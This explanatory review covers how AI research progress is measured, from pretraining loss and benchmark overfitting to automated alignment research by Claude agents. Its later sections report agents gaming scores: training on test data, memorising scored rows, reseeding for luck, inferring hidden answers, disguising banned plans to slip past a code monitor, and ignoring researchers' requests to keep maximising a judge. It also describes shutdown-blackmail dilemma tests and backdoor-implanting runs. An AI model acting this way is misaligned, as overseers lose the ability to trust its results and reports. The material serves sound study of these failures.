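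A similar dispute concerns the speed of research at Anthropic. METR attributed 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. After accounting for that extra computing power, he estimates that less than 50% of the acceleration is due to AI.

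Experiments can separate causes more cleanly, at least at sizes small enough to train many models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset. They couldn't compare the models by loss because the training data differed, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. These gave noisier results, so they repeated runs. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had produced a compute efficiency gain of 12.0 and better models a gain of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a better dataset helped old and new models by similar amounts.

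Patel and Han warn that the split may be different for large models. Many changes to model design allowed training on more chips without the run failing, which helps little in a small experiment. Careful data filtering may also matter less for a large model, which has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. Their figure of 3.7 for models agrees with the small-scale results of Gundlach and colleagues, and could be an underestimate for the same reason.

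Their result matters for automation because agents can test data improvements by training small models on different datasets and comparing them. Patel and Han credit this observation to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If data remains the main source of gains, agents may be able to speed up pretraining research considerably, although each new dataset would still need a test at full scale.

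### What loss leaves out

Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a finished model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.

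oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists examples from Kaplan's article, with scores from an index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140. A researcher who looked only at loss would have missed most of this progress.

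Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights to estimate how much progress in capability is not reflected in loss. Among models with equal loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year on an Epoch AI index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (between 35% and 75%, given statistical uncertainty) therefore came from something other than lower loss. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's choice of code distorted its curve. The result may not apply to companies that keep their models private.

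The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own showed a matching change. On 5 December three METR researchers suggested a reason, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to work through a problem before answering, and improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's models improved mostly in this way before 2026 and mostly through pretraining afterwards, their scores could have risen steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a research note that had less review than its reports.

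Kaplan's other two objections concern the use of loss as a limit on AI development. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree not to go below certain losses until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to oaoage, Kaplan replies that companies could change the measured loss by altering how they train the model or format the test, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Ivanov's extreme example of the first problem is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. A company close to an agreed limit would have a reason to make its loss look worse than it is, while researchers who use loss to choose between recipes have none.

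## Benchmark scores: what repeated testing does to them

After pretraining, developers rely mostly on benchmarks, because loss is a poor measure of whether a model can solve problems and follow instructions. A team might train a hundred versions of a model with different example answers, rewards or settings, score them all on the same maths and coding questions, and continue with the best one. Marking the answers is fast, cheap and objective. But a benchmark often has only a few hundred or a few thousand questions, so every score depends partly on luck, and the top-scoring version tends to have been lucky.

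### How selection inflates a score

Suppose that a model can answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind, and that a benchmark contains 1,000 of them. Its score depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include. The standard error, the typical size of this chance error, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0145, or 1.45 points.

Suppose a team tests 100 models, all with a true rate of 70% and independent errors. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard errors above the mean, so the top model will score about 73.6%, although it is no better than the other 99. The table gives the average inflation of the top score, in points, for other cases.

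| Equally good models tested | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 11 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 5.6 | 1.8 |

The number of questions in a benchmark affects score inflation more than the number of models tested. On a 1,000-question benchmark, testing ten times as many models adds about one percentage point to the inflation, while using ten times as many questions cuts the inflation by two thirds.

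Real models differ in quality, which makes selection more useful. If the candidates' true abilities have a standard deviation of 3 points, luck accounts for only 19% of the winner's expected lead on the 1,000-question benchmark. If the standard deviation is half a point, luck accounts for 89%. A team comparing very different ideas can therefore mostly trust the ranking, but a team adjusting the settings of a good recipe is mostly selecting for luck. Either team can remove the bias in the winner's score by testing the winner once on new questions.

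### Two large re-tests

For years, thousands of researchers tuned their models on the same few public tests, so many people expected the published gains to be partly an illusion. Two studies in 2019 tested whether they were.

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was the main test of image recognition for most of the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of smaller pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid crowd workers to check the labels. They then ran a decade's worth of models on the new pictures.

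Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the two scores followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model with 70% on the old test would get 57.5% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get 68.6%, so a 10-point lead grew to 11 points. Later models lost the least, but they should have lost the most if researchers had gained their points by adapting to the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could almost restore the old scores by using only the easiest ones. The benchmark had ranked models correctly, but its absolute scores depended on small details in how people chose the photographs.

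The second study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle divides each hidden test set in two. Entrants see their score on the public part throughout the competition, while their score on the private part decides the final ranking. The study compared the two scores and found little overfitting (adaptation to the particular test examples). Even among the top entries, the effect was typically below one point of accuracy.

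The size of the tests explains much of this. Among the competitions scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions had 35,247, but its public test had 249,344 examples. Even if all the entries had been equally good and independent, the highest-scoring one would have gained less than half a percentage point from luck. The exceptions Roelofs and colleagues found included a public test with 90 examples and a set of brain recordings from only seven people.

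Entrants who optimize directly for the public score can still overfit to it. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on Higgs boson data in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team placed first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the final one. An agent that edits code and keeps whichever version scores best does much the same thing, but faster.

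### Weak baselines and leaked answers

A large held-out test doesn't help if researchers compare a new method with a weak one. Wen and colleagues found this with optimizers, and it had happened earlier with recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences. Only seven were reproducible with reasonable effort, and carefully tuned simple methods often beat six of those. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everybody worked best, putting the right item among the top five suggestions 54% of the time, against 42% for the neural network.

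Weak baselines spread because each new neural method needed to beat only the earlier neural methods. If the first had never beaten a well-tuned simple method, a long series of real improvements on it could still produce methods worse than the simple one. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), a larger follow-up by the same group, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. The papers may have reported every score correctly, but their readers drew the wrong conclusion because the scores of well-tuned simple methods were missing.

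Leakage is a different problem, in which information from the test reaches the model during training. Suppose a hospital has several X-rays of each patient and divides the images at random into a training set and a test set. Many patients will appear in both, so a model can do well by recognising patients instead of diseases. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, collected reviews of such errors from many fields. One review in radiology found problems in all 62 papers it covered, and one in clinical epidemiology found them in 48 of 71.

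In a later essay, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan raised the count to about 650 papers in 30 disciplines, which they suspect is far too low. They became interested in the problem when political scientists claimed to predict civil wars with well over 90% accuracy, a result that turned out to come from leakage. They think researchers who develop machine learning methods have fared better than those who apply them in other sciences, partly because the developers have long competed on shared tasks.

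Shared tasks offer less protection when the agents being tested can search the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that such agents come across benchmark questions, and sometimes their answers, while searching. It concludes that the agents' exceptional scores come at least partly from these leaks, and recommends letting agents search only a closed collection of documents during tests.

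### Gains in reasoning that disappeared on the next exam

Small benchmarks were a problem again in 2025, when many groups reported that reinforcement learning had made small models better at mathematics. They often tested on AIME 2024, an American competition exam with 30 questions, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested the models under identical conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

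A model's word choice is partly random, so its answers to the exam differ from run to run. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the standard deviation between runs of the same model was 5 to 15 points on such small tests, and that changing the hardware could shift a score by up to 8 points. They therefore averaged ten runs, and also used the 2025 exam. The table shows some of their results, in per cent.

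| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1, trained from it | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepScaleR, trained from it | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (starting model) | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| Oat-Zero, trained from it | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| LIMR, trained from it | 30.7 | 7.8 |

The large gains reported for Open-RS1 vanished in the retest. Oat-Zero and LIMR kept their gains on the 2024 exam across ten runs, so those gains were not just luck, but they did not carry over to the next year's questions. Averaging more runs reduces the randomness in a model's answers, but it can't make up for having only 30 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the pattern as overfitting. The scores alone can't show whether the developers had tuned their methods to the 2024 exam or its questions had got into the training data.

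DeepScaleR improved on both exams, so reinforcement learning could work even on a small model. The weak results in the retest therefore reflect particular recipes and a poor way of testing them.

### The reusable holdout

The calculation for the best of 100 models assumes that nobody used earlier scores to design later models. When researchers do, the inflation can be much larger. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with data that contained no pattern. Each record had 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin flip, so no program could predict the labels of new records more than half the time.

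A simulated analyst had 10,000 records for training and another 10,000 held out for testing. The analyst looked for numbers in the records that correlated with the label in both sets, picked the 500 with the strongest correlations and combined them in a vote to predict each label. The program scored over 63% on the held-out records but 50% on new data. A single score on 10,000 records has a standard error of half a percentage point, so picking the best of even a million independent programs would have gained only two or three points. The gain here was larger because each of the 500 numbers had a small accidental correlation with the held-out labels, and the vote added these correlations up.

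Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which works as follows:

1. The researcher can do anything with the training data but cannot see the holdout.
2. To check a result, such as a model's accuracy, the researcher submits it to a program that computes the value on both sets.
3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold (4 percentage points in the experiment, plus a little random noise), the program returns the training value. The researcher learns only that the result held up.
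4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout value with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise hides the effect of any single record, so it is hard to learn the holdout's peculiarities from the answers. The budget limits how often a researcher can receive the more revealing kind of answer. In the experiment, the method prevented the false 63%, and the analyst still found a pattern when the data contained one.

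In theory, researchers can make an enormous number of checks as long as few of them fail. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that the safe number of uses grows roughly as the square of the holdout's size. However, the proven guarantee requires about 70 million holdout records for 1,000 checks, ten failures and answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability. The experiment worked with 10,000 records because it used much looser settings than the proof requires. For a benchmark with 1,000 questions, the method therefore offers no guarantee, but its principle of revealing as little as possible is still useful.

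*The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, applies the same principle to leaderboards. A submission receives a new score only if it beats the best so far. Blum and Hardt applied this rule to about 1,800 submissions from a Kaggle contest and got rankings very close to Kaggle's own. The rule did no harm there, but the contest was a weak test of its benefits because the entries had not overfitted.

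### Agents that submit hundreds of times

Human competitors alone can overuse a small test. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). A single agent running twelve experiments an hour, as Karpathy's did, would reach that number in five weeks.

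In the most direct measurement so far, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found no sign of overfitting. Claude agents developed models on eight datasets, including some for image recognition and language modelling. They made up to several hundred attempts per task and saw a score after each, but never the test examples. Their scores tracked those on a second, hidden test throughout.

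Bertran and colleagues think this is because good strategies are short. They asked one agent to summarise a winning strategy in 32 tokens and gave the summary to a new agent that had never seen any scores. The new agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A summary of that length has room for a type of model and a few settings, but little room for the peculiarities of thousands of test examples.

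The same idea gives a mathematical limit. If a search can end in only N different models, then with probability 1 − δ none of their scores on n test examples is wrong by more than

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

To keep N small, Bertran and colleagues told the agent only whether it had beaten its own record, not what it had scored. A run with 50 attempts and seven records can then unfold in about 14 million ways, and with 5,000 test examples the formula limits the error to 4.7 points. The agents did as well with this one bit of feedback as with full scores.

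These tests had at least 5,000 examples, so the result gives little reason to trust scores on a 30-question exam. The result also depended on agents having no direct access to the examples. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents that access and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the agents trained on the test data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better than on the hidden test. None of those 38 results passed the short-summary test, so it is an easy way to detect this kind of cheating, although it also wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

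Some agents game a benchmark without being encouraged to. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote programs to analyse recordings of Quran recitation, all with the same instructions and scoring loop. One agent kept its solutions general even when this lowered its score, while another memorised the rows that determined its score. Each behaved consistently across its runs. A company choosing between them by score alone would pick the one that memorised the rows. Agents doing alignment research have also rerun the same recipe with new random seeds and submitted the luckiest result.

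Agents can choose the wrong final answer even without memorising anything. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle competitions, in which agents picked their final entry by its score on data they had used throughout the search. Picking by the true test score instead would have raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that difference is luck, because picking the highest test score favours entries that happened to do well on the test data.

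Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how often an agent accepts a change that doesn't help. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest types, and the changes were always tested on the same 2,000 or 10,000 cases. Under selection rules modelled on current systems, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. The paper's own method accepted no changes of this kind. It told the model only which change, if any, had been accepted, and it required stronger evidence as the run went on.

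The method finished within 0.04 points of the best alternative, so the final programs were about equally good and the false acceptances did little harm to them. The greater harm would be to readers of the log, who would credit useless changes with an improvement and might build on them.

Strict control also makes small gains impossible to confirm. Suppose an agent has made five improvements in 99 rounds with eight candidates each. Those decisions could have gone about two trillion ways, and the method has to allow for all of them. At an overall error rate of 5%, it would accept a sixth improvement only if the probability of getting such a lead by luck alone were at most about 3 in 10²¹. If the test had 10,000 cases and the old and new versions got different results on 5% of them, the new version would have to score about 2 percentage points higher.

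Another option is to hide the deciding score from the agent and test the winner elsewhere. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had an agent propose 99 rewrites of another research agent's code over eight days. The agent being rewritten saw one set of scores while it worked, and its results on hidden data decided whether a rewrite was kept. Seven were kept, and the average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent the company's engineers developed over two years.

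The 0.778 is probably a little too high, since it is the best of about a hundred noisy grades. The stronger evidence is that the final agent matched or beat the engineers' version on all four outside benchmarks, which played no part in the selection. Its rate of reward hacking also fell from 55% at the start of the run to 32% on GPU kernel tasks, which the selection had not included.

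## Alignment research with a score: runs at Anthropic and Arcadia Impact

No test can measure whether a model will behave as intended in situations that nobody can list in advance. But alignment researchers can score agents on narrower problems whose answers the researchers already know. In 2026, teams at Anthropic and Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, set up such problems and left groups of Claude agents to work on them for hours or days.

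### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are better at the work than they are. Some of the supervisors' judgments will be wrong, and a system that learns from them may copy the errors. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels training examples, some of them wrongly. A stronger model learns from these labels, and the researcher looks for a training method that makes it better at the task than the weak model. This is possible because the stronger model often has the relevant knowledge already, so the labels only need to show it which task to do.

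In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* how they had handed this problem to agents. Their teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and their student 4 billion. The student had to judge which of two chat replies people preferred, whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, or whether a program was correct. The team knew the true answers, so it could measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

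PGR = (s − w) / (c − w),

where w is the teacher's accuracy, c is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on the true answers, and s is its accuracy when it trains without them. Suppose that the teacher gets 60% right and the student could get 80%. A method that brings the student to 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that brings it to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

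PGR gives objective and fairly fast feedback, since training one student took less than two hours. It becomes noisy if the teacher is nearly as good as the student. With a gap of 5 points instead of 20, one point of accuracy would change PGR by 0.2, so the team chose two models that were far apart in ability.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat task, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent proposed ideas, trained models and posted its findings to a shared forum. The agents never received the true answers, but they could send the student's predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR.

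The comparison favours the agents, because the two people tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The 0.23 fairly measures how well the known methods worked, but not what people might have found in 800 hours. Picking the agents' best method on the same test used to score it also inflates their 0.97 somewhat, but luck can't explain most of the difference. In the example above, picking the luckiest of a thousand equally good methods on a test with 1,000 questions would add about 4.7 points of accuracy, or 0.24 in PGR. A flaw in the test could explain much more, so results on other data are more informative.

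### From the chat task to new data

Wen and colleagues took two of the methods that agents had found on the chat task and applied them to maths and code. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method worked on both new tasks. The other worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied on guesses the student made before training, and these were much worse for code.

A third test used Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's production training system and a set of comparisons between chat replies. The method in this test corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the student's own initial opinion. Suppose that the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, the teacher picks B, and the teacher is right on 60% of similar examples. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

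0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73,

so the method overrules the teacher. If the student has no opinion and gives A a 50% chance, the same formula gives 0.40, and the teacher's choice stands.

With the small models, this method had a PGR of 0.78. With Claude Sonnet 4, the best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The model's initial judgments of these replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these judgments badly, because they made the model answer "A" or "B" without reasoning first. A better way of eliciting them might make the method work. So far, the only test at production scale has not shown that the agents' discoveries help at that scale.

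### Shortcuts that nobody predicted

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with weak supervision. On maths, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually the right one. On code, they worked out which programs came from the same language model and which of these groups contained more correct programs. They trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next. They also inferred some of the hidden answers from how the score changed with their submissions.

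Another shortcut was to run the programs and see whether they worked. This is good practice in ordinary software development, but it defeats the purpose of the experiment. Weak-to-strong supervision is meant to prepare for work that people can't check directly, and a method that depends on checking the answer will be useless for such work.

None of the authors had predicted any of these shortcuts, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Under more practical limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same shortcuts.

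A held-out test did not expose the shortcuts in the data either. Each task had a second test with different material, such as harder programming problems, but methods that exploited patterns in the maths and code data also did well on it, evidently because it contained the same patterns. The team had therefore let the agents search only on the chat task, which was harder to exploit, and recommends testing any method agents discover on completely new datasets.

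### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) moves from a stand-in problem to the bad behaviour of actual models. It covers ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, hallucination, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

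The agents started from a survey of earlier research, which other agents had compiled. In each round, an agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but could not see the questions. They worked for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising.

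For each benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining room for improvement that the method had gained:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

This resembles PGR, but it measures the gap to a perfect score instead of to the well-trained student's score. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean across benchmarks, which rewards similar progress on all of them. A method that closes 0.3 of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.30. One that closes 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.25, although its ordinary average is higher. A method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks scores zero.

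For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. For some failures this was a modest test, because it used a different part of a benchmark that the agents had already been optimising for. The power-seeking test, for example, used other games from the same collection. The gains also persisted when the team applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

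The audits were a stronger test because nobody had used them to choose the methods. They were run in Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a situation that might provoke the bad behaviour and talks to the model under test. A judge model then grades the worst thing the tested model did. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. However, the auditor and the judge were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each audit tested for the same kind of behaviour as the benchmarks.

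Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its other abilities.

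Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because people got one attempt per idea and never saw a score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result does show that making many attempts has become cheap. At $4 an hour per agent, five agents cost at most $960 for a full 48-hour search, not counting the GPUs, while eight hours of a person's work on one idea cost $1,200.

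Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents either, as 30 runs that began with one did about as well as 30 that didn't. In the weak-to-strong experiment, by contrast, agents scored higher when each began with a different rough direction. The agents in the later study started from a literature survey, which may be why they needed less guidance. They also stayed close to that literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on one earlier paper. Agents like these will probably spread any hidden flaw in a field's favourite approach.

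### What the safeguards caught and missed

A monitoring model read each method's code before training and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. After the runs, a second check of all 1,601 methods flagged 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In the other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned plan to get it past the monitor. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result. The 2.4% is a minimum because it counts only cheating that other Claude models detected.

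The check on general abilities could miss large losses, because it rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the original model's. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the study, that a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. The intervals were wide because the tests were small. With 200 questions and a score of 60%, each interval extends almost 7 points in both directions, so two intervals can overlap even when the scores are 13 points apart.

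After training with each of the ten reported methods, the model scored lower on following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be due to chance. If training had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of all ten scores dropping would be about one in a thousand. The tests weren't fully independent, because all used the same questions and several used the same original model, but a real decline is still the more likely explanation. A summary could accurately list the methods as having passed the check on general abilities and still omit this decline.

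The study's final test used a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for it. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. In this test, the agent optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

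Chen and colleagues state most of these limits, and they later removed "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized". They did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their methods trained for half an hour against fixed tests, but some failures may appear only during days of unsupervised work. Agents also can't optimise against a failure that nobody has noticed, because no benchmark measures it.

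### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

In the same month, Arcadia Impact's alignment team described three runs of its own. In each, four to six Claude agents submitted results to a shared leaderboard, which ranked them by a score on hidden data. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

Besides checking the leaderboard, the team periodically copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. A judge model then rated how well the answer and the agent's behaviour matched the researchers' intentions. An agent can lie in such an interview, but the interviews led the team to several problems that the researcher in charge had missed.

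In the first run, the agents had to teach a model invented bundles of concepts, such as "red, dog, triangle", so that it could complete a bundle from some of its members. The score rose steadily and the researcher thought the run had gone well. The interviews showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's, and another had stopped using the public test and optimised the hidden score directly. A third had decided the hidden score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions to benefit from the noise. These behaviours did not spoil the overall result.

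In the second run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and make it survive further training. Their first attempts scored close to the maximum, so the leaderboard could no longer separate good methods from better ones. The agents then devised their own harder tests and eventually found backdoors that random further training did not remove. The team considered this by far its most successful run, and a repeat with one agent fewer went similarly. But the agents' descriptions of their work became so hard to understand that people struggled to check it.

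The third run had no objective test. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading through the AI safety community, and a judge model graded each draft. The agents soon worked out that the judge gave different grades to the same text. They began resubmitting identical drafts until one got a high grade, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. The researchers intervened and asked for better science, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. A second attempt with a different Claude model had the same outcome.

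One agent in that second attempt did useful work for a while. After a restart cleared its memory of the conversation, it stopped resubmitting drafts and collected data from a research forum. Then it lost first place on the leaderboard and went back to trying to raise its score. Its skills were the same before and after, so in this case competition for first place seems to have affected its behavior more than any lack of ability did.

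Arcadia's team thinks the second run went best because the agents could not raise the score any further and so worked toward the task's purpose. Another explanation is that the task provided good feedback. The agents could build a harder but still objective test by training a model further and checking whether the backdoor remained. An agent writing a blog post has no comparable way to build a better judge. If this explanation is right, removing the score from the third run would not have made it go well.

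The three runs can't show which of these explanations is right, because they differed in task, scoring and openness, and the team selected them as illustrations. Repeats of the same task suggest that the behaviour was not a fluke of one run, but they can't separate the effect of the score from that of the task. For the blog post, the agents also had to argue for a fixed conclusion, which the team suspects may have signalled to them that honest research was not the point. A better experiment would give the same task to many groups of agents and vary only the scoring.

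The evidence on repeated submissions is more consistent. Agents resubmitted or reseeded work in both Anthropic studies and in two of Arcadia's three runs, both when scores were objective and when a judge gave them. In a hobby project, a programmer told Claude Fable that its true goal was to do well on a hidden test, and it still used its last 13 submissions to try new random seeds for the same algorithm. Resubmitting helps whenever a leaderboard keeps an entry's luckiest score. An organiser could remove most of the incentive by rescoring the leading entry several times before giving it first place.

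Scoring the work again would not help if the judge makes the same mistake each time. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that a model's rating of a piece of work can be surprisingly poorly correlated with actual progress. Agents sometimes wrote reports that convinced a reviewing model they had achieved something when they had not. Occasionally this happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact type of cheating.

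### How well the scores track alignment

Even when a score improves without cheating, the improvement may be narrower than it looks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a test in which Claude faces fictional dilemmas. In one, an engineer is about to shut Claude down, and Claude has found private information it could use for blackmail. Others give Claude an opportunity to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

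The team first tried the obvious remedy, which was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well. This helped only a little until the team improved the answers by having the AI also explain its values. The team then tried data in which a user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice.

| Training data | Size, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
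|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets worked equally well on this test but differed on a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice did best in the audit, while training on cases similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour there. An agent that saw only the test score would have had no reason to prefer the better method.

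Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on test-like cases can be harmful, because it hides the problem without fixing most of it. They had seen something like this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the newer methods throughout. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

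The result seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that audit scores improved as benchmark scores rose. Part of the reason is probably that their agents had to improve several different benchmarks at once. When they let agents optimise only one, the improvement did not generalise. Chen and colleagues also audited for the same failure in new situations, whereas Kutasov and colleagues looked for many kinds of misbehaviour, so a method could easily pass the first sort of audit and fail the second.

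In the ten-failure study, too, methods with equal scores could differ in ways the scores didn't show. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judge model rated as novel. These methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as the usual ones. In the audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

The effect of alignment training also depends on what the model learned before it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the values they were supposed to have, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. A method that agents discover on one small model may therefore have a different effect on a model with different earlier training.

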